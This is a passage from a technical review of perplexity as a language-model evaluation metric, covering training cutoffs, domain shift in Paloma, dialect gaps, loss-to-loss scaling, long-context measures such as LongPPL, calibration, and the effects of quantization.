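The next table, calculated from the team's results, shows how much larger or smaller text from 2023 was after compression than the 2017–2022 average. It includes gzip, an ordinary compression program that has not learned from other text, so changes in its results show whether the text itself became more or less repetitive.

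| Compressor | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +4.5% | +4.9% | +7.0% | −1.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | +31% | +10% | +14% | −0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | +3.0% | +4.7% | +3.1% | −1.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | +18% | +11% | +7.8% | −0.7% |
| gzip | −0.3% | +2.2% | −9.6% | −0.2% |

Gzip compressed news from 2023 less well than earlier news, so part of the models' decline on news may have nothing to do with their cutoffs. Newer code was more repetitive and gzip compressed it better, but the models still did worse on it. They did hardly any worse on newer scientific papers, perhaps because academic style is consistent, as Li, Guo and colleagues suggest. Lazaridou and colleagues did find an effect of date on scientific abstracts, but they compared two models on the same text, which is a more sensitive test.

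The largest models declined most on new text but still compressed it best. LLaMA 65B compressed Wikipedia text from 2017–2022 to 3.6 percent of its size and text from 2023 to 4.7 percent, while LLaMA 7B compressed the 2023 text to 7.8 percent. A model that has memorized more of its training text can decline more on new text. Li, Guo and colleagues treat a small decline as a sign of robustness, but a model that did poorly on the old text can also have a small decline, so the score on new text is a better basis for ranking models.

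Even that score may include some memorization. The Wikipedia test follows the same 500 articles from month to month, and their average length grew only from 55,000 characters in 2017 to 61,000 in 2023, so much of the 2023 text was probably years old. LLaMA 65B compressed these articles to 4.7 percent of their original size but BBC news from the same year only to 8.0 percent, which suggests that it had memorized many of the passages.

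A newly published article is a better test because the model is less likely to have memorized it. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) reports that a compressor based on Llama-3 reduced news from December 2025 to 0.75 bits per character, compared with 2.58 for Zstandard, a conventional compression program. The Llama-3 compressor reduced well-known books such as *Alice in Wonderland* even further. Memorization probably explains part of that difference, but novels and news also differ in how predictable they are.

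A test on new text also depends on knowing when the training data ended. Li, Guo and colleagues assumed that 2023 was largely unseen for every model, although one of the models came out that November. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that training data often end well before a model's release, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. Zhu and colleagues took the release date as the cutoff, so some of the text they counted as old may have been new to the models. According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), they found that newer models were more capable but often declined faster on later tasks.

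Researchers who train their own models can choose the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which builds language models from Polish text published before 1918, lists several families of models built this way. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Researchers can use such families to study how a model performs on text newer than its training data, without waiting for new text.

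A model's training cutoff needs checking, because a later preface or a wrongly dated book can put later text into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks the cutoff by measuring bits per byte on descriptions of 2,344 dated historical events. The figure should be higher for events after the cutoff. A modern model helped select the events, so the list favours events that modern models know.

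### Keeping scores comparable

Every new test set has a different entropy floor, so a score on text from 2026 is not comparable with a score on text from 2024. Over long periods the differences can be very large. *Institutional Books* (2026) scored scanned books with Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern model. The typical result fell from about 2.5 bits per byte for books from the 17th century to 1.0 for books from the middle of the 20th. Older spelling and vocabulary explain some of this difference, and so do scanning errors, which are probably more common in older books.

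Using the same text every time, as OpenAI does with its own code, keeps the scores comparable. But as the text gets older, later models have more chances to train on copies of it. The alternative is to change the test set and score all the older models again each time. This requires access to the models' probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide and which nobody can get once a model has been withdrawn.

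Scoring both models on the same new text removes the difference in difficulty but leaves the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose one model's data end in 2023 and another's in 2025, and the newer model's loss is 0.12 nats lower on web pages from 2026. At TiC-LM's rate of about 0.04 nats per year, the two-year difference in cutoffs would account for 0.08 nats, leaving 0.04 for better prediction in general. This correction is rough because the rate varies widely between subjects. The rate would be close to zero for NumPy's documentation and probably higher for political news.

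A comparison of training methods should include that correction or, better, use models trained on data from the same period. Someone choosing a model to use in 2026 has no reason to subtract the advantage of newer knowledge, because they will benefit from it.

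## Does a good fit to one corpus carry over to other kinds of text?

Researchers use the phrase "beyond the training distribution" for three kinds of test text: unseen documents of a familiar kind, text from a domain that was rare or absent in training, and text with features that filters removed from the training corpus. Which sense applies depends on the model's training data as well as the test. The table is for a model trained on C4.

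| What is new to the model | Example | Does C4's held-out split test it? | Does Dolma's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the document | Another recipe page | Yes | Yes, in its web pages |
| The domain | Posts from a Reddit forum | Hardly | Yes |
| Features that filters removed | Curly brackets in code | No | Yes, in its code |

For a model trained on Dolma, the same Dolma split tests performance only on new documents, because the training data cover all of the split's domains and went through the same filters. Text written after the training cutoff can belong to any row of the table.

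### Paloma's six baselines

Among Paloma's baselines, the three models trained only on Common Crawl text had the largest failures. The models trained on mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb had perplexities above 10,000 on the Pile's Ubuntu chat logs. The third, trained on C4, did far better on the chat logs but had a perplexity of 8,056 on the Pile's arXiv papers.

Those figures come from the 2023 preprint. The published version has no Pile domains and instead reports a perplexity of 391,171 for the C4 model on RedPajama's copy of arXiv papers, which was processed differently. Perplexities of 20, 8,056 and 391,171 correspond to losses of 3.0, 9.0 and 12.9 nats per token.

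The difficult texts contain a lot of non-prose, such as LaTeX, shell commands and usernames in angle brackets. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included too little code and similar text, or that the trouble may come from applying a single set of cleaning filters to a single source. Filters alone don't explain the pattern well. mC4-en applies C4's methods to many more crawls, yet the models trained on C4 and mC4-en failed on different domains. The mC4-en and RefinedWeb models failed on the same domain despite different filters.

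The three models trained on mixed sources (Dolma, The Pile and RedPajama) had no such failures, and the relative gaps between their perplexities stayed nearly constant throughout training. A developer choosing between mixed corpora could therefore train a small model on each for a short time and expect the ranking on a given source to hold after a much longer run. The exception was the RedPajama model, whose perplexity jumped at its last checkpoint on several sources, most sharply on tweets. This may be because its training loss had just recovered from a small spike.

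Magnusson and colleagues compared the six models on individual domains, sorted by the models' median perplexity. Some pairs of models, such as the RedPajama and Pile models on the 100 subreddits, differed by about the same amount on every domain. The models trained only on Common Crawl were less consistent, with perplexities well above the median on some domains and close to it on others. Even on ordinary websites, the mC4-en model's gap from the median varied irregularly across the largest sites in C4, which are themselves part of Common Crawl.

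The Pile model also had irregular gaps, but in its favour, with perplexity far below the median on some academic fields and programming languages. The Pile contains many papers and much code, so the model may have learned those domains without becoming better at scientific text or code in general. Leaked test text could also explain the low perplexity on programming languages, because the team did not decontaminate code.

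The three Common Crawl models also scored worse than the others when all the standard and fine-grained sources except code were pooled. But Paloma samples most domains about equally, and most of them do not come from Common Crawl, so the pooled score doesn't measure which model would best predict a random web page. A model trained only on web pages could well do best at that.

### Unequal gains from longer training and larger models

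Average perplexity falls as developers train models for longer or make them larger. To find out whether every domain benefits, Magnusson and colleagues compared each baseline after about 20 billion and about 150 billion training tokens, and calculated a rate of improvement for each domain:

rate = ln(earlier loss / later loss) / log₁₀(later tokens / earlier tokens)

For example, if loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 nats, the rate is ln(3.0/2.7) / log₁₀(7.5) = 0.12. A negative rate means the model got worse.

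For four of the six training corpora, longer training helped on almost every domain. The models trained on those four got worse in only six of 2,340 combinations of model and domain, while the C4 and mC4-en models got worse on 65 and 43 of the preprint's 585 domains, respectively.

It did not help all domains equally. In the median comparison, the most improved domain gained 1.57 times as fast as the least improved one, or 1.94 times as fast without the C4 and mC4-en models. The second figure is easier to interpret because a ratio of rates means little when some of the rates are negative.

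The gains from larger models had a similar spread across domains. The team compared Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and every domain improved with each increase in size. The median ratio between the most and least improved domains was 2.02. But the Pythia models were all trained on The Pile, which mixes many sources. The 65 domains that got worse with longer training are a reason to doubt that size would also help everywhere for models trained on C4.

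Slow improvement can have harmless causes. In one of the preprint's examples, the model improved least on a collection of mathematics exercises, but its perplexity there was already lower than on the domain where it improved most, so it may have had little left to learn.

The formula also uses the whole loss, including the floor. Suppose two domains both have a loss of 3.0 nats, with floors of 1.0 and 2.5, and training removes a fifth of the reducible loss in each. The losses fall to 2.6 and 2.9. By the team's measure, the first domain improved about four times as fast, although the model learned the same share of what it could in both. Differences in floors alone could therefore produce a twofold spread. Magnusson and colleagues treat unequal improvement as a reason to examine a domain more closely, not necessarily as a fault to correct.

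### Dialects and national varieties of English

The Paloma preprint has two sources for varieties of English. One contains tweets in African American and White-aligned English. A statistical model sorted the tweets using location data and census figures, so the labels are approximate. The other is the International Corpus of English, collected by local research teams in Canada, East Africa, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Jamaica, the Philippines, Singapore and the United States. Writing and transcribed speech are separate domains, except for the United States, which has only writing. Of these two sources, the published version keeps only the tweets.

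The most informative result on dialects compares two Pythia models on the same African American and White-aligned tweets. Researchers averaged the loss for each token over all its occurrences. The 7-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity on both sets of tweets, but the 1-billion-parameter model did better on some individual tokens. Of those tokens, the smaller model predicted 77.6 percent better in the African American tweets and 71.3 percent better in the White-aligned tweets. So for many tokens, the larger model did better than the smaller one in White-aligned tweets but worse in African American tweets.

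Both models were evaluated on the same tweets, so the difference does not come from one dialect being harder to predict. But it is only about six percentage points, and these percentages count rare tokens the same as common ones. The result shows that a larger model can widen the gap between dialects on particular words, but not that it does so on average.

A simple gap between two communities' perplexities is much harder to interpret. For a single model, it has two parts:

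loss on A − loss on B = (floor of A − floor of B) + (excess loss on A − excess loss on B)

Only the second part reflects how well the model has learned each variety. The first depends on the topics, the length of the texts and how the corpus presents them. The international corpus, for instance, keeps markup tags for things like changes of speaker. An earlier version of the tweets, used in the HELM benchmark, had an error that turned emojis into strings of hexadecimal digits. If one group of writers used more emojis than the other, that error would have changed the gap between the groups.

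Tokenization can also make a dialect look better predicted than it is, because a tokenizer built mostly from standard English will split many dialect spellings into several pieces, which can lower the loss per token. Several of these factors may act at once and in opposite directions, so even equal perplexity on two dialects doesn't prove that a model has learned them equally well.

Comparing two models' gaps in loss between the same two sets of text cancels out the lowest loss achievable on each set. If one model has a loss of 3.6 nats on African American tweets and 3.2 on White-aligned tweets, and another model with the same tokenizer has 3.3 and 3.1, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 nats. The lowest achievable losses are the same for both models, so the second model's excess loss above them is lower by 0.3 nats on the African American tweets and by only 0.1 on the White-aligned tweets.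 We can't tell from these numbers whether the remaining gap of 0.2 nats is a shortcoming of the model or a difference between the texts.

Magnusson and colleagues argue in their preprint that lower perplexity on a dialect suggests a better chatbot for the people who speak it, a claim that does not appear in the published version. The argument has some force, because a model that assigns very low probability to a user's wording may also misread it. But a chatbot's usefulness depends on its answers, which are often in standard English, and on its training after pretraining. Magnusson and colleagues also acknowledge that their metrics may not capture what each community values. A more direct test, which perplexity can't replace, would be to ask a chatbot the same questions in several dialects and compare the quality of its answers. A large gap in perplexity between dialects is a good reason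 to run that test.

### The loss-to-loss relation

Testing a model on hundreds of domains would be less necessary if its loss on one corpus predicted its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) looked for such a relation in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* by training 88 models on each of six corpora. FineWeb, its educational subset FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus are wholly or mostly English text, ProofPile 2 is mathematical, and StarCoder is code. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and all used the same tokenizer.

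The losses on any two corpora followed a curve called a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the two corpora, and E₀ and E₁ are estimates of the losses that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The reducible loss on one corpus, meaning the loss above this limit, is roughly a constant times a power of the reducible loss on the other. The "shift" refers to subtracting one limit and adding the other. Researchers estimate K and κ from pairs of measured losses.

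The formula covers two situations that are easy to confuse. In the "train-to-train" version, L₀ and L₁ are the losses of two models with the same size and number of training tokens, each tested on text from its own corpus. In the "train-to-test" version, they are the losses of a single model, first on text from its own corpus and then on text from the other. This version measures whether a good fit carries over. A third version, "test-to-test", compares two models trained on different corpora and tested on the same third text.

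#### A fitted example

For models trained on FineWeb-Edu and models trained on StarCoder, the train-to-train fit is

code loss ≈ 0.63 · (web loss − 1.97)^1.10 + 0.85

Suppose a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.97 nats per token on held-out pages. Its reducible loss is 1.00, so a model of the same size trained on the same number of code tokens should have a loss of 0.63 + 0.85 = 1.48 on code. If a larger web model reaches a loss of 2.47, its reducible loss is 0.50. Raising that to the power 1.10 gives 0.467, so the predicted loss for the matching code model is 0.63 × 0.467 + 0.85 = 1.14.

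The web model would score worse than 1.48 or 1.14 on code because it has seen little code. The code models' losses are lower than the web models' largely because the lowest achievable loss is lower for code than for web text.

#### Why such a curve might exist

The curve follows if the loss on each corpus obeys a scaling law of this form, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants for that corpus:

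L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

Raising everything after E to the power κ and multiplying it by K gives an expression of the same form, with both α and β multiplied by κ and with new values for A and B. The formula therefore turns one corpus's scaling law into another's. It also implies that the best model size for a given amount of computing power is the same for every corpus. That held roughly for these six corpora, although some are all code and others mostly English. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't rule out other forms of the scaling law.

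The curves can greatly reduce the training needed to predict loss on a new corpus. When the team had full results for one corpus but only eight small models for a new one, a scaling law translated from the old corpus explained 98.6 to 99.1 percent of the variation in loss on the new corpus. A scaling law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45 and 97.5 percent. The curves also predicted the losses of models trained with about 20 times as much computing power as any model used to fit them.

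#### What happens when one model meets another corpus

The train-to-test results are less encouraging. For models trained on corpora with little or no code, such as FineWeb, each further reduction in loss on web pages brought a smaller reduction in loss on code. The exponent κ describes this effect. If κ were 2, removing the first half of the reducible loss on web pages would remove three quarters of the reducible loss on code, and removing the second half would remove the last quarter.

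Even a perfect model of one corpus would not be the best possible model of another. The last term in the train-to-test version is the loss that a model would approach on the second corpus after unlimited training on the first. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this limit can be much higher than for a model trained directly on the second corpus. It was higher even between SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, which look fairly similar.

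The sentence endings in HellaSwag give an idea of the size of the effect. The estimated limit on the correct endings is 2.12 nats per token after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder. More code would not close that gap of 0.36 nats, but English training text would. A developer who wants a good fit to some domain should include that domain in the training data instead of relying on scale. (Curves that link a model's loss on text to its results on tasks raise further problems.)

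*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that shifted power laws relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another across a wide range of architectures and training set-ups, and that changing the pretraining data altered these curves most. If two models trained on the same data reach similar training losses, their test results should therefore be similar too, even if their set-ups differ. If their training data differ, equal losses on C4 do not imply equal losses on legal text or chat logs. Outsiders can infer less about a model with secret training data because they don't know which curve it follows.

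### When the prediction should fail

Brandfonbrener and colleagues think a bad estimate of the floor is the most likely cause of failure. Errors in the floor matter most for the best models, because their losses are closest to it. The team estimated FineWeb-Edu's floor as 1.97 nats with their own scaling law and 2.00 with an older one. For a model with a loss of 3.00, this difference changes the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 3 percent. For a model with a loss of 2.10, it changes the reducible loss by 23 percent, from 0.13 to 0.10. A curve that fits small models almost perfectly can therefore be wrong for a much larger one, and the team expects problems beyond the twentyfold range it tested.

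The fits were also noisier at high losses, where the power law may not hold. All the models shared one set of training choices, including a context of only 512 tokens, and the team says other batch sizes, learning rates or sequence lengths might change the results. It seems especially risky to apply results from such short contexts to books and long chat threads, where later text depends on text from far earlier.

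Features that filters removed are a more basic problem. C4's filters removed text with curly brackets, so a perfect model of C4 would have an infinite loss on such text, and a finite limit estimated from small, imperfect models could hide this. With positive K and κ, the formula also implies that whenever a model's loss on its own corpus falls, its loss on every other corpus falls too. It therefore cannot describe the domains on which the C4 baseline's loss rose during training. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues used finished training runs and did not train on C4, whereas Paloma compares two stages of one run.

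A cautious evaluator would therefore use a loss-to-loss curve only for models trained on the same corpus as the models used to fit it, and only for text whose main features appear in that corpus. A few direct measurements on the new domain take little compute compared with training, and they would immediately reveal a failure like the one on arXiv papers.

### Do improvements carry over to other languages?

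Researchers often test a new training method by its effect on held-out English text and hope it will work equally well elsewhere. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, checked one such method in six languages. The method trains a model briefly on artificial strings of matching brackets before any natural language. Earlier work on English had reported, from a single run of a one-billion-parameter model, that the method reached a given loss with a third fewer training tokens.

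The team trained a separate model for each language, mostly on web text, and measured its loss on 2,000 held-out documents from mC4 in that language. The experiment therefore tests whether a method's benefit carries over, not whether one model's fit does. For the smallest models, the team combined four kinds of bracket strings with two tokenizers, giving eight set-ups per language, and ran each one with three random seeds.

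| Language | Better in all three runs | Mixed | Worse in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If the method had no effect and each run were as likely to gain as to lose, a set-up would gain in all three runs one time in eight. Among eight set-ups, the expected result would be one consistent gain, one consistent loss and six mixed outcomes, which is the result for Albanian. The evidence is much stronger for English and weak for the other four languages, except for the set-up that combined the Llama tokenizer with nested brackets of 128 types, which gained in every run in all six languages.

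The tokenizer made a large difference. With Gemma's tokenizer, which splits the numbers that stand for brackets into separate digits, only two of the 20 non-English set-ups gained consistently. All the models were small and trained on only about 655 million tokens of natural language, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Riazhskykh and colleagues also checked whether more than 20 properties of the languages, such as sentence length and word endings, could explain the results, and found almost no stable relation.

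Their main recommendation is to repeat training runs before adopting a method. The same caution applies to small differences between Paloma's baselines on a single domain, because only one model was trained on each corpus. A different random seed might have changed which domains the C4 and mC4-en models handled worst.

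## What does a single average hide?

Splitting a score by domain still leaves one average over all the tokens in each domain. It gives a "the" that any small model can predict the same weight as the one name in a paragraph that takes real knowledge to predict. Two models can therefore have the same perplexity and make very different mistakes.

### Frequent and rare words

Magnusson and colleagues broke Paloma's losses down by item in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so every occurrence of "the" in the test text counts toward a single item. Common items had a lower average loss than rare ones, but they occur so often that about 5 percent of the items accounted for roughly half of the total loss. This result is for Pythia 7B on the largest websites in C4, and other models and sources gave similar results.

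Rare words, names and facts have little effect on the average because they make up so few of the tokens. Suppose that one token in 1,000 states a fact, such as the year of a battle, and that a model's probability for these tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The average loss rises by ln(100) / 1,000 = 0.0046 nats, and perplexity rises by less than half a percent. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the tokens, the model could offset this by multiplying its probability for "the" by 1.1 wherever the word occurs, which lowers the average loss by 0.05 × ln 1.1 = 0.0048 nats.

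In the five-token example, one improbable word quadrupled the perplexity, but only because it was a fifth of the text. In a sample of a million tokens, the same 10 extra bits would add 0.00001 bits per token.

Pythia 7B had lower perplexity than Pythia 1B on every domain, but the smaller model had the lower average loss on 8.5 percent of the items in text from C4's largest websites and on 32.1 percent of the items in tweets. The share was highest among rare items, where chance plays a part because each average covers few occurrences. But the smaller model was also better on about 10 percent of the most frequent items, and chance is a poor explanation for those. One of them was "I", which occurs 14,703 times in the International Corpus of English. For some items, such as "BR" in C4, the larger model got worse during training while the smaller one improved.

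A difference in perplexity between two sentences can likewise come from tokens other than the ones being tested. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, gave four open models prompts built from sentence pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They measured how much of the difference came from the words that decide which sentence is correct. On two grammar tests, those words accounted for at most half of the difference. They conclude that the models rely partly on other cues. But a changed word is part of the context for every later token, so some of the difference should come from later tokens even in a model that has learned the rule perfectly.

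### Long documents

An average over all tokens also hides whether a model uses text from far back in a document, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. In a long report, for example, only 5 percent of the tokens might depend on something many pages earlier.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on tokens that depend on distant text | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Loss on all other tokens | 2.10 | 1.95 |
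| Average loss | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Perplexity | 7.5 | 7.4 |

Model B has slightly lower perplexity, although it makes poor use of the earlier pages. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between models' perplexity and their understanding of long texts, and suggested that perplexity may reflect only local information.

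*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on LongEval, where a model has to find a number in one line of a very long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number has to come from the list. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the models' accuracy, while perplexity on the other words had almost no relation to it.

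Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues developed a measure called LongPPL that picks out the relevant tokens automatically:

1. A capable "evaluator" model scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as likely (a gain of 2 nats) and gives it a probability above 13.5 percent (a loss below 2 nats).
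3. The model under test then reads the full text, and its perplexity on the key tokens alone is its LongPPL.

The probability threshold removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, the gain from the full text separated the answer tokens from the rest with 85.6 percent accuracy on its own and 98.2 percent with the threshold added.

Fang and colleagues then computed both measures on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

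| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with Qwen2-72B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL with Llama-3.1-8B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

Training results also suggest that the key tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 100 steps, the model's LongEval accuracy was 46 percent, compared with 24 percent after ordinary training. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the gain was never more than 2 points.

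LongPPL depends on the evaluator, the model that selects its key tokens. When each model selected its own key tokens, LongPPL did not separate good long-context models from bad ones. Using a fixed evaluator avoids this problem but leaves out tokens that the evaluator predicts poorly. If a model uses distant text better than the evaluator does, its score doesn't reflect that advantage on those tokens.

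#### How often does distant text matter?

Fewer than 10 percent of the tokens in the government reports gained more than 2 nats from distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40 percent of tokens in almost all of its tests, and that it always improved more tokens than it made worse. The two results are compatible because the second counts improvements of any size, and distant text helps many tokens only slightly.

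Ordinary perplexity may still work when the models are very similar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues extended the context window of one base model, LLaMA2-7B, by several methods. The resulting models' perplexity on government reports correlated with their scores on long-context tasks.

Even models trained on the same data can differ widely in how well they handle long inputs. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about seven billion parameters with the same data and tokenizer, then extended their context windows in the same way. The models differed only in details of their architecture, such as whether attention in some layers was limited to the previous 4,096 tokens. Their scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs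 of 32,000 tokens.

| Predictor of the HELMET score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 29% |
| Loss at the end of the context extension | 6% |
| Perplexity on WikiText before the extension | 39% |
| Perplexity on academic text and code before the extension | 1–20% |
| Number of potentially harmful architectural choices, out of four | 67% |

WikiText was the best of 11 held-out samples, so its 39 percent may be partly luck. Perplexity before the extension could not have measured how well the models used very distant text, since they had trained on at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The loss at the end of the extension is stronger evidence, because by then the models were training on sequences of about 64,000 tokens. LongPPL, by contrast, correlated closely with HELMET and RULER.

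For web text, LongPPL is of limited use because most pages are short. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that the score often becomes unstable, with occasional extreme values, on documents with fewer than 10 key tokens. The paper measures short-context performance on C4 and LongPPL on government reports. On short chains of reasoning, LongPPL can be worse than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures of how well different reasoning strategies work and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

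### Wrong answers with low perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a confident model must fail on some inputs where its perplexity is nearly perfect. Their theorem is about copying. The model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly. The theorem assumes the following:

- The model is a Transformer of the usual "decoder-only" kind, with a common type of position encoding.
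- It always outputs the more probable bit, and no probability falls below some tiny positive minimum.
- There is an infinite string of which it copies every initial stretch correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

Then, for every sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies wrongly, although its loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, its loss on the strings it miscopies approaches zero as they get longer.

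The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough share of a long input hardly changes such a model's output probabilities. Flipping one bit in a string of N bits changes only 1/N of the string, so if the string is long enough, the model's output stays the same and the model repeats the original string instead of the altered one. The one wrong bit adds a limited amount to the total loss, which becomes negligible when averaged over all N bits.

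For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit of the original 10,000-bit string, and a copy is wrong in one bit. The model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9 nats to the total loss. Averaged over 10,000 bits, this raises perplexity only from 1.0010 to 1.0017.

Veličković and colleagues checked this with strings of zeros, some of which ended in a 1. In both a small Transformer trained to copy and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed as the strings got longer, while the perplexities on the two kinds of string converged. The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

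The theorem has little bearing on ordinary text. A web page doesn't have a single correct continuation, and its entropy floor prevents a model from being nearly certain of every token. The theorem shows that failures exist beyond some length, but not how common they are, and that length may exceed a real model's context window. It compares one model's scores on two inputs, so it doesn't show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly. Its main lesson is that averaging can hide a mistake that ruins a long answer.

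### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković and colleagues argue that perplexity would have a problem even without averaging over long texts, because it combines a model's accuracy with its confidence. They consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right with frequency a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c:

loss = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
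|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 1.84 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 2.53 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |

Perplexity would favour a model that is right 70 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.70 over one that is right 80 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.99. Each mistake adds 4.6 nats to the second model's total loss, because it gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.01.

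An equal-perplexity curve shows how accurate a model must be at each level of confidence to match the perplexity of a given starting model. Setting the loss equal to the starting model's loss L and solving for the accuracy gives

required accuracy = (L + ln(1 − c)) / (ln(1 − c) − ln c)

where c is the new confidence. For the 70 percent model, L is 0.611, so a model with a confidence of 0.99 needs to be right 86.9 percent of the time just to draw level. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100 percent.

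The curve can also slope downwards if the starting model is accurate but underconfident. A model that is right 90 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.60 has a perplexity of 1.74, while one that is right 80 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.90 has a lower perplexity of 1.72.

One reply is that logarithmic loss is designed to penalize overconfidence. For any fixed accuracy, the loss in this example is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. A model with a confidence of 0.99 that is wrong one time in five gives misleading probabilities, and its perplexity of 2.53 is worse than the 2.00 of a coin flip. If used for compression, it would need an average of 1.34 bits to store each correct answer, while the 70 percent model would need 0.88. The 70 percent model is therefore better for anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

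The 80 percent model is the better choice for someone who only wants the most probable answer. Lowering its confidence to 0.80 would reduce its perplexity to 1.65 without changing any of its answers. A gap in perplexity can therefore reflect calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) rather than what the models get right.

To see how often perplexity and task score disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested each one on new strings. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation between loss and task score was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst perplexities. Checkpoints that scored well but had poor perplexity tended to be confident.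 The experiment shows that perplexity can mislead on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show how often this happens on text, because it covers only one artificial task, on which Transformers are known to struggle with longer strings.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or removing some of the weights (pruning). They then check its perplexity to see whether it still works.

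Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested quantized versions of 27 models on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to use a given word in a sentence and, separately, to define it. When they quantized two of the models from 16 bits to about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by almost the same percentage, but only one of them could no longer define many of the words it had defined before.

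| Model | Rise in perplexity | Correct definitions before | Correct definitions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 90% | 87% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 84% | 48% |

The smaller model kept using the words fluently. Before compression, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it denied that "dirge" was an English word but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The two rises in perplexity are not strictly comparable because the models have different tokenizers, but a user could not tell from either figure alone that one model had lost nearly half of its definitions.

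Perplexity did detect severe damage, rising from 9 to 21,797 for a version of Qwen2.5-3B that produced only gibberish. But it did not show which abilities had suffered. All eight models with fewer than two billion parameters lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and an average over tokens is least sensitive to rare words. This pattern may not hold for every kind of knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite a study of models with eight to nine billion parameters in which compression hurt performance more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

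In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B with six methods and tested it on financial tasks. The classification tasks included judging a sentence's sentiment, and most of the question-answering tasks required calculations from company reports.

| Version | Perplexity on WikiText | Classification score | Numerical question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
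| SmoothQuant (quantized) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (quantized) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (quantized) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (quantized) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
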